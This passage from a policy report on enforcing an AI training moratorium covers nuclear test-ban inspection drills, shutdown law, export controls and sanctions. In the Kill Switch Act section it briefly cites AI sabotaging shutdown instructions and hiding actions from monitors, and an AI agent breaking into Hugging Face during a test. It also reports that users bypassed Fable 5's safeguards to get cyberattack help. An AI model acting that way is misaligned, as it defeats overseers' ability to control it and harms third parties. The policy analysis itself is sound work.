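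*Did Maridia Conduct a Nuclear Test Explosion?* (Mackby, 2015) describes the Jordan exercise, which Mackby attended as a technical observer. In the scenario, the monitoring system recorded a magnitude 4 seismic event in the fictional country of Maridia at 5:54 a.m. on 28 October. Detectors then found xenon-133, a radioactive gas that can come from a nuclear explosion, and neighbouring Alluvia requested an inspection. Maridia called the accusation unfounded, blaming an earthquake for the tremor and a factory making medical isotopes for the gas.

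Under the treaty, an Executive Council of 51 states has 96 hours to decide on an inspection request, and at least 30 members must vote in favour. In the scenario, the council approved the inspection on 3 November, and the inspectors had six days to reach Maridia. The CTBTO has no standing inspectorate, so it had to call people from a roster, book their flights, and check and ship 150 tonnes of equipment. Its staff met the deadline. Six days is fast for such an operation, but ten thousand H100s would need only about half that time to reach 10^24 FLOP.

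Specialists from China, France, Germany, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, several with long experience of nuclear testing, spent two years preparing the scenario together. They considered 150 possible locations. To create evidence where no nuclear test had ever taken place, they set off three chemical explosions for the seismic sensors and added radioactive gases to some samples before the laboratory analysed them. They also buried pipes and borehole casings for the inspectors to find (Labak, Sussman and colleagues, 2016, *Use of Geophysical and Remote Sensing Techniques*). Only the control team knew the scenario in advance. This is encouraging for a moratorium led by the United States and China, because experts from rival nuclear powers were able to design an exercise together and keep the scenario secret from the inspectors.

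More than 250 experts from about 50 countries took part, 40 of them as inspectors. The search area beside the Dead Sea covered 1,000 square kilometres, the most the treaty allows. Inspectors started with flights, satellite images and seismic sensors, and marked 29 areas of interest. They narrowed these down to two, one around a locked door in a hillside and the other in an old quarry. They then used more intrusive methods there, such as mapping small variations in gravity and drawing gas from holes in the ground.

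The Maridian team made this difficult within the rules. When the cap of a pipe came off in an inspector's hand, the team's leader threatened to bar the inspectors from the site. He also said permission for heavy drilling machines usually took three weeks, although the machines arrived after a few days. After the inspectors showed interest in the quarry, Maridia declared part of it off limits, which the treaty permits for up to four square kilometres. In a real inspection, evidence is lost during such delays. Half of any xenon-133 decays every 5.24 days, so only about 1% would be left after five weeks.

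Gas samples from the quarry eventually showed two forms of xenon, as well as argon-37. One expert told Mackby that this could be strong evidence of a nuclear explosion. On 6 December the two teams signed and exchanged a document setting out the preliminary findings. Maridia still maintained there had been no test. The exercise stopped there because the treaty leaves member states, not the inspectors, to judge what the findings mean.

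The head of the evaluation team, John Walker, called the exercise successful "on its own terms" and better than its predecessor, in CTBTO's *Largest-ever CTBT on-site inspection exercise concludes successfully*. Experts who spoke to Mackby were also strongly positive overall, but listed a number of faults:

- Some inspectors missed obvious signs, and the team took too few samples.
- The team underestimated travel times and did not review its data well enough to rule out unsuitable sites.
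- A high-resolution camera and some radiation detectors malfunctioned, probably because staff had not operated the equipment often enough while it was in storage.
- The team took longer than expected to find radioactive iodine at the quarry.

Rodents also chewed through cables almost every day, and some data was lost. The mountains limited the network of seismic sensors in ways the team had not expected after smaller exercises in Austria and Hungary. Few of these faults would have come up in a tabletop exercise, where participants assume that cameras work and everybody arrives on time.

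Even so, the exercise was easier than a real inspection in some respects and harder in others. Organisers compressed a process that can last 130 days into 30, which put the inspectors under more pressure, but Maridia's team had only about 25 people, fewer than a real state would send. Controllers also injected events to keep the inspection within the scenario and make sure it met its objectives. A conference poster, *The gap between On-Site Inspection and Integrated Field Exercise* (2025), argues that some artificiality is unavoidable and points to organisers' freedom to choose the location. The inspectors in Jordan also knew that organisers had prepared something for them to find, whereas inspectors responding to a real but ambiguous alarm would not know whether there was anything to find.

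### From Sri Lanka to Namibia

The CTBTO planned to follow the Jordan exercise with two workshops in 2015 and a new action plan for its member states by the end of that year, a cycle of repairs much like FEMA's. It later approved Sri Lanka as host of the next exercise (*Sri Lanka to host next on-site inspection integrated field exercise in 2025*). In November 2025 the CTBTO announced, without explaining the change, that Namibia would host it instead, from 10 October to 20 November 2026.

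Hartman (2026) reports in *N$150m nuclear field exercise kicks off in Erongo* that the search in Namibia began on schedule, over an area of about 900 square kilometres. Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026) puts the equipment at 150 tonnes again and mentions external evaluators. Robert Floyd, the CTBTO's head, told Chernenko in *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»*, an interview for the Russian newspaper *Kommersant*, that about 250 experts, including Russians, took part from more than 60 countries. Floyd said the scenario's designers had again planted physical evidence, this time without nuclear material. If the evaluation takes as long as the one planned after the Jordan exercise, its results will not be complete until late 2027.

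Preparations for the 2026 exercise already show how readiness changes between exercises. In *On-Site Inspection Integrated Field Exercise in 2026 (IFE26)*, Summers and Bramnik compare the inspection techniques tried in 2008 and 2014 with those available for 2026. Gravity mapping, for example, was not used in 2008, was fully tested in 2014 and was available for 2026. Drilling was not used in either earlier exercise and was still mostly a concept in 2026.

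Inspectors in Jordan analysed argon-37 on site with the only portable laboratory of its kind, relying on support from member states. For Namibia, Summers and Bramnik list only off-site analysis as available, with a field capability still in development. An organisation can evidently demonstrate a capability in one exercise that it does not possess or cannot keep for the next. One stated aim for 2026 was to confirm that existing capabilities had survived, which was sensible after twelve years.

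### The political decision

ConvEx tests the response to an accident, force-on-force exercises test the defence of a site, and the field exercises test an inspection. For a moratorium, the hardest step may be the one Iklé asked about, when governments must decide what to do about a finding.

The CTBTO has practised making decisions, but only ones that come before an inspection. In June 2022 it held its first tabletop exercise for senior managers, in which Floyd and all six directors worked through problems that could arise before an inspection, according to the CTBTO. In a second one, a year and a half later, managers debated their options and made recommendations to Floyd. A separate exercise with about 70 participants covered the days between an inspection request and the inspectors' departure. The CTBTO says part of the work was gathering information for the governing body's decision.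 These exercises prepare the staff who advise governments, but they do not cover the governments' own decision.

Simulations of the Executive Council itself have mostly been educational. Participants in one CTBTO course played different countries and voted on whether to approve an inspection. Arms Control Wonk's *Simulating the Executive Council redux* (2013), a first-hand account by the person who played the organisation's director-general in two such simulations, describes them as realistic. In the 2012 game, the council settled the matter without a vote and did not authorise an inspection. This decision matters because even a team that can reach any country in six days is of no use if the council never sends it, yet the exercise in Jordan began after an imaginary council had already approved the inspection.

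A limited search found no exercise in which governments had to choose a response to a finding of non-compliance. The search did not cover the UN Security Council, the IAEA's Board of Governors or the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. These bodies may have rehearsed such decisions, perhaps in private, so the result is only weak evidence that nobody rehearses them.

Such rehearsals may be rare, or at least secret. A government that played itself honestly might reveal which allies it would excuse and what losses it would refuse to accept, and a future violator could use that information. Diplomats might therefore play a firmer government than the one they serve. They could avoid this by playing other countries, as the students did, but the exercise would then test how well they understand their foreign colleagues rather than what their own ministers would do.

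## Standing legal authority to act on a violation

Governments that have agreed on a response still need a law that allows it. Standing authority, the first part of readiness, is a power officials can use without new legislation or treaty decisions. Malo Bourgon, who runs MIRI, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that building an "off-switch" for AI means having the technical, institutional and legal capability to stop, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca.

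Officials without standing legal authority may rely on a broad interpretation of a law written for another purpose. This can be quick, but they can't be sure a court will accept that interpretation. Even officials who have the authority may be unable to use it promptly if nobody has decided who drafts the order, how much evidence it requires, and who delivers it outside working hours. Lawyers would then have to settle those questions while the training run continued.

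### What officials must be able to do within days

Stopping an illegal run takes at least five powers, and each raises its own legal questions.

- Entering a data centre: inspectors need a right of entry that survives a refusal at the gate. In the United States this usually means a warrant. The Supreme Court held in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) that workplace safety inspectors need one if the owner refuses, though they need not show evidence of a crime.
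- Ordering a shutdown: the order has to bind whoever controls the chips, which may be the building's owner, a cloud company or its customer.
- Preserving evidence: logs and saved copies of the weights can prove the violation, but the copies may amount to a nearly finished model, so inspectors also need the power to seal or remove them.
- Freezing assets: banks need an order that names the right company, and it has to arrive before the money moves.
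- Sharing intelligence: if the first sign of a violation comes from an informant, the agency that recruited the informant must be able to show other governments enough to convince them.

No American law caps training compute, so a moratorium would need new legislation. Legislators could write these powers into the same act.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The closest thing to a dedicated shutdown law is the US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill introduced on 23 July by Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee in late November and that Lieu wanted it passed before the outgoing Congress ended. If it isn't, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in January.

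The AI Kill Switch Act, a US bill, would require large AI companies to keep the technical ability to stop a model from answering requests, cut off its users and shut it down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Covered incidents include sabotage of a shutdown instruction, an AI system hiding its actions from monitors, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage. The company would have to preserve the weights and operating records and confirm that it had obeyed, and officials would verify this by audit or inspection. The company would carry out the order itself, because the bill gives the government no direct access to its servers, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*.

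In *AI is already too powerful*, Lieu (2026) describes the response as graduated, with shutdown as a last resort. The text does require an order to be proportionate to the incident, but the Secretary need only consider a graduated framework when writing the rules for companies.

The bill would do little to enforce a compute cap. Exceeding a cap is not a covered incident, and a credible warning is not enough for an emergency order. The bill also applies only to companies that offer the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, and a model in training has no customers. The bill may not even cover the breach that preceded it. Broadband Breakfast points out that an OpenAI agent broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July during an internal test of an unreleased model, and the bill excludes incidents in structured testing.

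The size threshold is also far too high for this purpose. The bill covers systems whose development took more than $100 million of computing at cloud prices. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 700,000 H100-hours, which would cost roughly $2 million at an assumed $3 an hour. A developer could use almost fifty times the computing allowed under either draft treaty before reaching the bill's threshold.

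Companies would have to obey an order "as soon as practicable", with no fixed deadline. The penalty for defiance is at most $20 million a day, or $60 million over a three-day run. The bill also does not require any testing, so a company could maintain its shutdown capability for years without using it, and the department could go just as long without using its power to issue orders.

### Export controls and the suspension of Fable 5

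The US government has already shut down a frontier AI model using export controls, which were meant for something else. The Commerce Department, which controls exports of sensitive technology, can send an "is-informed" letter privately telling a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict chip sales to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

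On 12 June 2026 the US government sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5, a model released three days earlier, or Mythos 5, a version without the same restrictions. Officials had heard that users could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and get help with cyberattacks. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and the company had 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

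Two weeks later, Commerce let certain "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). The department withdrew the remaining restrictions on 30 June, after 18 days, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

The response was impressively fast, with no more than three days between the model's release and its worldwide shutdown. But the government saved time by skipping steps. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company had seen a demonstration, which in its view exposed only minor flaws that other public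 models could also find. Kessler said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. A senior official blamed the company's reaction to the warning, according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026). Without a published finding, outsiders had little basis for judging these claims.

The legal basis was also uncertain. Commerce cited a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies, and a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, finds no precedent for using these grounds against every foreigner. Commerce had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely was not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give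 Commerce power over remote access, which would be unnecessary if Commerce already had it.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* goes through the argument in more detail. Giving a foreigner controlled technology inside the United States can count as an export, but only if the technology is "released." Someone who types a question into Fable 5 receives an answer and never sees the weights or the source code. Commerce could reply that foreign laboratories can train their own models on the answers and so extract the technology indirectly. However, the same regulations do not treat giving a foreigner compiled software in the United States as an export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

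Legion, a legal software company whose Canadian developers had lost access, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside (NDTV, *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access*). It dropped the case after Commerce withdrew the restrictions (Sawicki 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*). The power therefore remains untested in court, and the next company to receive such a letter may decide to fight it.

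It would also be a poor fit for a training run. The June letter controlled who could use finished models, but a company that trains a model in the United States with American staff exports nothing. Commerce could disrupt a run by barring foreign employees from working on it, but that would be an indirect way to enforce a cap. The company also obeyed the order within hours despite considering it mistaken, so the episode offers little evidence about how the government would handle a refusal.

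### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act is the obvious American authority for freezing a foreign violator's assets. It lets the president, after declaring an emergency over a foreign threat, block transactions and freeze property in which foreigners have an interest. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled, by six votes to three, that the act does not authorise tariffs. Asset freezes are legally safer because the act expressly allows the president to block property. But a sanctions plan that included emergency tariffs would now need another statute to authorise them, and the ruling makes it risky to rely on the act's general wording for powers it does not list.

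According to the Harvard Law Review, the act would be an even weaker basis than export law for cutting off access to a model, partly because it exempts "informational materials". It is also of little use against an American company whose training run involves no foreign money or customers.

### Europe and China

The EU's AI Act has given the European Commission enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model, and require its provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission therefore has full standing authority, with an office and a written procedure for using it.

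The European Commission's express powers under the EU AI Act concern models on the European market and do not include ordering a company to stop a training run. Providers must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. A company with a hundred thousand H100s could decide on such a run and finish it in three days, well before the notice was due.

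China's position is harder to assess from outside. Its national emergency plan, revised in early 2025, includes AI security among the risks that authorities must watch, and Xi Jinping called that April for early-warning and emergency-response systems for AI. The Chinese government probably has all the power it would need over domestic companies. Treaty partners would want to know which office would sign a shutdown order and what evidence it would require, but a general emergency plan does not settle either point.

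### From an inspector's finding to the Security Council

Members of a moratorium would also need some authority over each other. The IAEA's statute provides the best-known procedure. Inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the 35-state Board of Governors. The Board calls on the offending state to correct the breach and reports it to the UN Security Council and General Assembly. The IAEA can withdraw its own assistance, but only the Security Council can impose sanctions that bind every UN member. Such sanctions need nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States.

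The UN took more than four years to impose sanctions on Iran. Pierre Goldschmidt, who headed the IAEA's safeguards department until 2005, proposed that the Security Council make one of the decisions in advance by adopting a generic resolution that would bind all states without naming any. If the IAEA found a state in non-compliance, the resolution would oblige that state to give inspectors wider access than usual and suspend its most sensitive nuclear work until they had resolved their questions. Goldschmidt reasoned that governments can agree on a rule more easily before they know whose ally will break it. The Council has not adopted such a resolution.

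A version for AI could require any state found to have exceeded the cap to halt the run and admit inspectors within a day. It would be harder to pass than the nuclear version, which places few demands on the five permanent members because the Non-Proliferation Treaty already accepts them as nuclear-weapon states. The United States and China would be among the states most likely to be subject to an AI resolution, and either could veto it. Automatic consequences would also make the finding more contentious, because a government protecting an ally can now vote for a finding and argue about the penalty later, but under Goldschmidt's rule it would have to oppose the finding.

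MIRI's draft treaty depends less on the Council. Article XII, in the version on the website for *If Anyone Builds It*, a book by two of the institute's leaders, allows a member to act alone if it has credible evidence that a state or other actor is developing superintelligence in breach of the treaty, or is about to. The target may be a state that never joined. Permitted actions include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and destroying hardware by military force, but only as a last resort. Sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council should come first, except in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations".

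That exception could cover most of the cases that matter, because a large run can finish within days and a visa ban will not stop it. Sanctions would come before force only against a slow violator, unless governments had prepared them to take effect within hours.

Article XII also invokes the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, but the Charter refers to an armed attack, and a training run is not obviously one. Members promise not to treat protective action against them as a provocation, but non-members have not promised this and may respond with force.

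### Abuse and the safeguards against it

A minister with the power to close a data centre overnight could use it to punish a critic. Anthropic's other dispute with the Trump administration makes this a realistic worry. After the company refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. In August 2026 Judge Rita Lin found that the designation was unlawful retaliation, writing that "the empty invocation of national security is not a blank check", as quoted in MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*.

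The next month, a divided appeals panel found that the Pentagon was justified in citing national security to exclude Anthropic's models from its supply chain, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*. Some observers suspected that the Fable letter was part of the same dispute. According to Mondaq, Commerce had a factual basis for concern because the models could reportedly help with cyberattacks. Both explanations could be partly right.

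But withholding a standing power does not prevent this sort of abuse. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* objects that the administration had no law for suspending AI models and that an executive order issued that same month had ruled out mandatory licensing. The administration used export law anyway. Hoefer (2026) warns in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that a series of such orders can become, in effect, a rule that nobody debated. Even Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe deployments, provided a transparent statute governs the process. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who called the June order a "standardless export letter", quotes Amodei as asking for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

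The AI Kill Switch Act includes some of this protection. A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and no answer would count as a refusal. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days, and Congress would receive a report on every order. MIRI's draft treaty requires a state that takes protective action to publish its purpose, targets and conditions for stopping, and the Executive Council reviews the action.

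Nearly all of this review happens after the event, which is hard to avoid when a run can finish in days. The review therefore has to be fast. Legion sued on the eleventh day of the Fable suspension, and a week later there was nothing left to rule on. If an order expired after 72 hours unless a judge confirmed it, the company would get a hearing while a ruling could still make a difference.

A short halt on limited evidence is easier to justify for training than for a model in use. If the alarm proves false, leaving 10,000 H100s idle for three days costs about $2 million at $3 per GPU-hour, and the run resumes from its last saved copy. Withdrawing Fable 5 disrupted a product that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. A law could therefore require less evidence for a three-day pause in training than for a longer halt or a recall.

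### Rehearsing the law

Lawyers can practise using these powers without shutting anything down. The cheapest method is a timed legal review. Organisers give each ministry's lawyers a set of facts, a draft order and perhaps six hours to identify the provision that authorises it, the officials who must approve it and the objections a court would raise. If the draft is the Fable letter, a competent team should find Commerce's old advice on remote access within an hour or two.

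Treaty texts need the same treatment. One clause of Article XII ends protective action when the AIAI verifies that the threat is gone, while another relies on certification by the ISIA. Both names presumably refer to the same agency, but a state under attack might not accept that reading.

A mock application to a judge can test whether the evidence is strong enough to justify entering a data centre. Government lawyers receive a file of power readings, chip records and perhaps an intelligence report that they are not allowed to disclose, and ask a retired judge for permission to enter. Other lawyers argue for the operator, and could object that Miotti's draft counts only 32-bit arithmetic. Evaluators record how long the application took and what else the judge wanted to see. Repeating the hearing with weaker files and different judges would give officials a rough idea of how much evidence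 is enough. A mock hearing couldn't settle whether the power to enter is itself lawful, because American federal courts rule only on real disputes.

Officials can also serve a draft order on an operator that has agreed to take part. They would time how long it takes from the minister's signature until someone able to cut the power has authenticated the order and knows exactly what it requires. The operator then walks through the shutdown, stopping before the last step. This would show whether the order names the right company and covers the saved copies of the weights. It can also reveal unintended consequences. If Commerce had tested its June letter with Anthropic beforehand, it would have learned that an order to exclude foreigners would shut the models down for everyone.

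The legal review should come first, and early. Officials can correct a wrong name on an order in an afternoon, but if the review finds that no law authorises the order, the legislature may need months to pass one.

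## Sanctions prepared before a violation

A shutdown order works where the government can send someone to the building that houses the chips. If the chips are abroad, or the owner ignores the order, governments would probably turn to sanctions, such as freezing the violator's money, blocking its imports and forbidding companies to deal with it. Pre-positioned sanctions are penalties that governments prepare before any violation. They consist of a list of targets, a legal basis for acting against them, and a trigger, which is the event or decision that brings the penalties into force.

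A prepared list is only one of these parts. A finance ministry may keep a list of companies it would like to sanction without having agreed with anyone on when to do so. An automatic penalty has all three parts, and officials have no choice about imposing it once the trigger is met. Pre-positioned sanctions can be automatic, or they can require a minister's signature.

A public threat may have none of the three. On 1 December 2021, US Secretary of State Antony Blinken warned Russia of "high-impact economic measures that we have refrained from pursuing in the past", in a statement quoted by the London Defence Conference (2024). Russian officials could not tell from the warning which banks were on a sanctions list, or whether America's allies had agreed to one.

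### How snapback reverses the veto

The best-known prepared trigger is the snapback rule in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. The deal lifted the UN sanctions imposed since 2006, and Security Council Resolution 2231, which endorsed it, set out how they could return. Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025) describes the steps:

1. A party that believes another is in "significant non-performance" of the deal takes the complaint to a joint commission, which has up to 35 days to resolve it.
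2. If that fails, the party notifies the Security Council, which starts a 30-day clock.
3. If no member proposes a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted within ten days, the Council's president must propose one and put it to a vote.
4. If the Council has not adopted that resolution when the 30 days are over, the old sanctions apply again without any further decision.

A permanent member of the Security Council can normally veto new sanctions. Under snapback, the Council votes on whether to continue sanctions relief, so a veto brings the sanctions back. Sievers and Daws (2015), in an online update to their handbook *The Procedure of the UN Security Council*, report that some diplomats called this "reversing the power of the veto". John Bolton, a former US ambassador to the UN, objected that other states could later use the same device against the United States. Sievers and Daws reply that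 any permanent member could veto a resolution setting up such a device.

In an AI version, Washington and Beijing would likewise each have to accept penalties that the other could bring into force alone, though each would gain the same power over the other. There would also be no earlier sanctions to restore, so the Council would have to adopt penalties and suspend them on the same day.

The drafters would also have to specify who may start the countdown. The United States tried to start it in August 2020, two years after leaving the Iran nuclear deal. It argued in a letter circulated by the United Nations (2020) that Resolution 2231 names the participants and that the list is "fixed over time". Most of the Security Council disagreed. According to Crisis Group, American diplomats lobbied other members to propose a resolution continuing sanctions relief, so that the United States could veto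 it, but no member was willing.

### The return of UN sanctions on Iran

France, Germany and the United Kingdom notified the Council on 28 August 2025. In their letter, they cited more than 8,400 kilograms of enriched uranium, over 40 times the agreed limit. They had offered to extend the deadline if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its most highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. The timing also mattered because the snapback provision was due to expire on 18 October and Russia would take over the Council's presidency that month.

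South Korea, which held the Security Council presidency in September, put forward the required resolution on 8 September. It failed on 19 September with four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions, so no permanent member had to veto it. A week later the Council rejected a Russian and Chinese attempt to delay the sanctions by six months, as Massoud (2025) reported in *UN Security Council blocks bid to delay Iran 'snapback' sanctions*. The sanctions returned at midnight GMT at the end of 27 September.

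Thirty days is much shorter than the 52 months that the first UN sanctions took. But it is still a day longer than an illegal training run on a thousand H100s would take, and the joint commission could add another 35 days.

National authorities then had to put the sanctions into their own law. The EU did so on 29 September through six legal instruments, according to the law firm Steptoe. The UK reapplied all 121 UN designations on 1 October (UK government, *UK reimposes UN sanctions on Iran*, 2025). Pakistan had voted to keep the relief but still issued an order giving effect to the restored sanctions (Government of Pakistan, 2025), which suggests that an automatic legal duty can bind governments that would not have voted for the sanctions. Entries in the list published by the Swiss sanctions authority, SECO (2025), are dated 12 December, eleven weeks after snapback.

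The restored list was also old. Iran Watch (2025), which tracks Iran's weapons programmes, had called an earlier UN list "woefully out of date" because it contained dead people and defunct or renamed companies, and it found similar faults in the revived one. The British announcement included General Qasem Soleimani and the nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, both killed in 2020. The EU did better, at least on paper: it deleted dormant entries it had decided not to revive, and the Council of the EU (2025) reported that ten other countries had aligned with its decision.

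Russia and China say the snapback was invalid because the three European states had broken their own commitments under the deal and so lost the right to use it. Russia adds that the European states had not exhausted the dispute procedure, which they started in January 2020 and then suspended. Both governments also maintain that Resolution 2231 expired in October 2025 and that any remaining UN sanctions ended with it.

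Russia and China's objections could not stop the UN sanctions on Iran from returning, but they have badly weakened enforcement. The committee that oversees the sanctions had not met in the year since its revival, according to Arab News' *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* (2026). It has no chair, and diplomats told The National that Russia and China had rejected all eight experts proposed for its monitoring panel (*Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran*, 2026). On 17 September 2026 the two countries vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate, although eleven Security Council members voted for it. Siasat's *Russia, China veto UN bid to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026) mentions the alternative of a monitoring team outside the Council. Such a team was set up for North Korea after Russia ended the UN panel there in 2024.

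Security Council Report had warned of almost exactly this before the sanctions returned. Under the rule, a veto could not stop the sanctions from returning, but it could still block the appointment of people to monitor them. Sanctions committees normally decide by consensus, so one hostile member can block any decision. The parties to an AI agreement would need to appoint and fund its monitors before anyone had a reason to object.

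Snapback also did little about the governments' own reluctance, because a rule that lets one state act alone still depends on that state's willingness to act. Iran had been reducing its compliance for years, yet the Europeans used the mechanism only seven weeks before it expired, though they may have been right to keep negotiating until then.

The sanctions did not soon produce compliance either. Iran said it would suspend its new arrangement with the IAEA, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*, and a year later inspectors still could not verify what had happened to its 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. American and Israeli attacks on Iran before and after snapback make it impossible to say how much the sanctions contributed to either outcome.

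### The sanctions on Russia

The allies who sanctioned Russia in 2022 used a few months' warning to prepare, though they had no snapback rule. Daleep Singh, the White House official responsible for international economics at the time, told the US Senate a year later that the sanctions came from intense work with the EU, the G7 and others before the invasion (Singh 2023, *Statement by Daleep Singh*). Singh was defending his own policy, but his testimony is unusually clear about what the allies were trying to do.

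The aim before 24 February was to deter the invasion by showing that the allies were able and ready to impose severe penalties together. When talks stalled, American negotiators put Gina Raimondo, the Commerce Secretary, on the phone to tell reluctant allies that they would not want to be holdouts once the body bags were coming out of Ukraine. Everybody signed up before the invasion, according to Fortune (2022), and Raimondo thought the threat of an imminent attack had produced both the agreement and its speed.

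Once the invasion began, the allies acted "within hours and days", in Singh's words. They cut off Russia's largest state-owned banks, which held about 80% of the banking system's assets, and froze about $300 billion belonging to its central bank. They also restricted exports of advanced technology such as semiconductors. Nearly forty countries eventually joined the United States.

The allies had not settled everything in advance. Their initial round of sanctions did not expel Russian banks from SWIFT, the international payment messaging system, though they added that measure within days. Officials told the local American news station KION that the omission was partly to placate European allies who used SWIFT to pay for Russian fuel. The same officials considered unity more important than severity at the start, because it gave the governments enough trust in each other to go further.

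Deterrence failed. In a speech published by Brookings (2024), Singh said officials understood long before February 2022 that President Putin was probably already set on invading. That may be true, but the explanation is also convenient for the people who designed the threat. Putin may have doubted that the allies would act (a low *r* in the algebra used for Iklé's argument), expected to survive whatever they did (a low *L*), or wanted Ukraine too much to care (a high *G*). We cannot tell from one failure which of these was decisive.

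The sanctions damaged Russia's economy, but the damage came more slowly than the announcements. The rouble lost half its value at first, and annual inflation reached nearly 18%. Yet the economy shrank by only 2.5% in 2022, according to Russia's central bank, and Singh admitted that he had expected a larger fall. He argued that much of the harm would take years to appear. That delay may be acceptable when the aim is to weaken an army, but it is too long to stop a training run.

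The Russian case is good evidence that governments enforcing a moratorium could apply sanctions within days if they prepared, but it is weak evidence that this would deter a violation. The allies also had months to persuade one another, because Russian troops gathered in plain sight. Governments would probably get less warning of an AI violation, since the first sign of an illegal training run might be a power reading from a cluster that is days from finishing it.

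### Games about sanctioning China

Singh urged the US government to test its economic tools in war games, including against opponents who adapt. Think tanks have run some games like this for a crisis over Taiwan. The results are useful here because China would be the hardest country to punish for violating a compute cap, apart from the United States.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, ran an economic strategy game for *No Winners in This Game* (2023). The paper found that limited sanctions were less likely to change China's policy, but that the United States and its partners might avoid severe ones because they could not predict the damage to their own economies. To deter China, they would have to show united resolve well before a conflict, but such resolve has historically appeared only once a crisis has arrived, as Raimondo said it did in February 2022.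 CNAS concludes that China could therefore underestimate what the allies would do.

Lawfare's *America Needs a Single Integrated Operational Plan for Economic Conflict With China* describes another exercise in which retaliation featured prominently. China's team considered export restrictions so harmful to both sides that one participant called them a "murder-suicide package". The American-led coalition backed military escorts for shipments to Taiwan. At the end of the last turn described, it was unclear whether the economic conflict would become a military one. The exercise suggested that everybody would suffer heavily, China probably most. A sanctions plan that covers only the first penalty would leave ministers to improvise their response to China's retaliation.

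CNAS returned to the subject in *Whither the Coalition?* (2026), which used interviews and discussions of hypothetical crises to study Singapore, India and Germany. None of the three was keen on imposing sanctions in advance as a deterrent. All would find it very difficult to support severe sanctions without strong American leadership, and would quickly become less willing to join if Taiwan appeared to have started the conflict. Disputes over blame might be less of a problem under a moratorium, since a finding by an impartial inspectorate would leave less room for them. CNAS also found that, because foreign companies depend on the dollar, they might obey American sanctions even where their governments did not adopt them.

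That leverage disappears if the violator is an American company protected by its government. CNAS reports that officials and experts in the three countries would consider sanctions futile without the American economy behind them. The other members would have to rely on whatever they supply to American data centres.

### A list for a compute cap

A sanctions list for a compute cap would start with the violator, its owners and the companies that buy chips for it. It would also need to include the businesses that keep its chips running. The table shows what each of these businesses could do and how soon the violator would notice. The times are estimates that assume the business cooperates.

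| Business | What the penalty would have it do | Time before the violator is affected |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | Close the violator's account and seal its stored data | Minutes to hours |
| Data-centre operator | Disconnect the machines | Hours |
| Power or maintenance contractor | Stop supplying fuel, spare parts and repairs | Days to months |
| Chip supplier | Stop deliveries, replacements and technical support | Weeks to months |
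| Bank, lender or insurer | Freeze accounts, stop loans, cancel cover | Hours for rented chips, months for owned ones |

Only a few of these measures could stop a three-day run on ten thousand chips. A ban on new chips would not affect chips already installed. The slower penalties would make the next run harder and add to the loss a potential violator must consider. They would have to cost the violator far more than the run, which is cheap at this scale.

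Most businesses in the table would have done nothing wrong. A cloud provider may not know what a customer is training, and freezing its assets would punish thousands of other customers. It would make more sense to instruct these businesses to stop serving the violator, and to penalise them only if they refuse. The same applies to chip suppliers. CNAS warns that sanctions on China's semiconductor industry could disrupt critical American supply chains, and blacklisting a major supplier under a moratorium could do similar damage to lawful computing.

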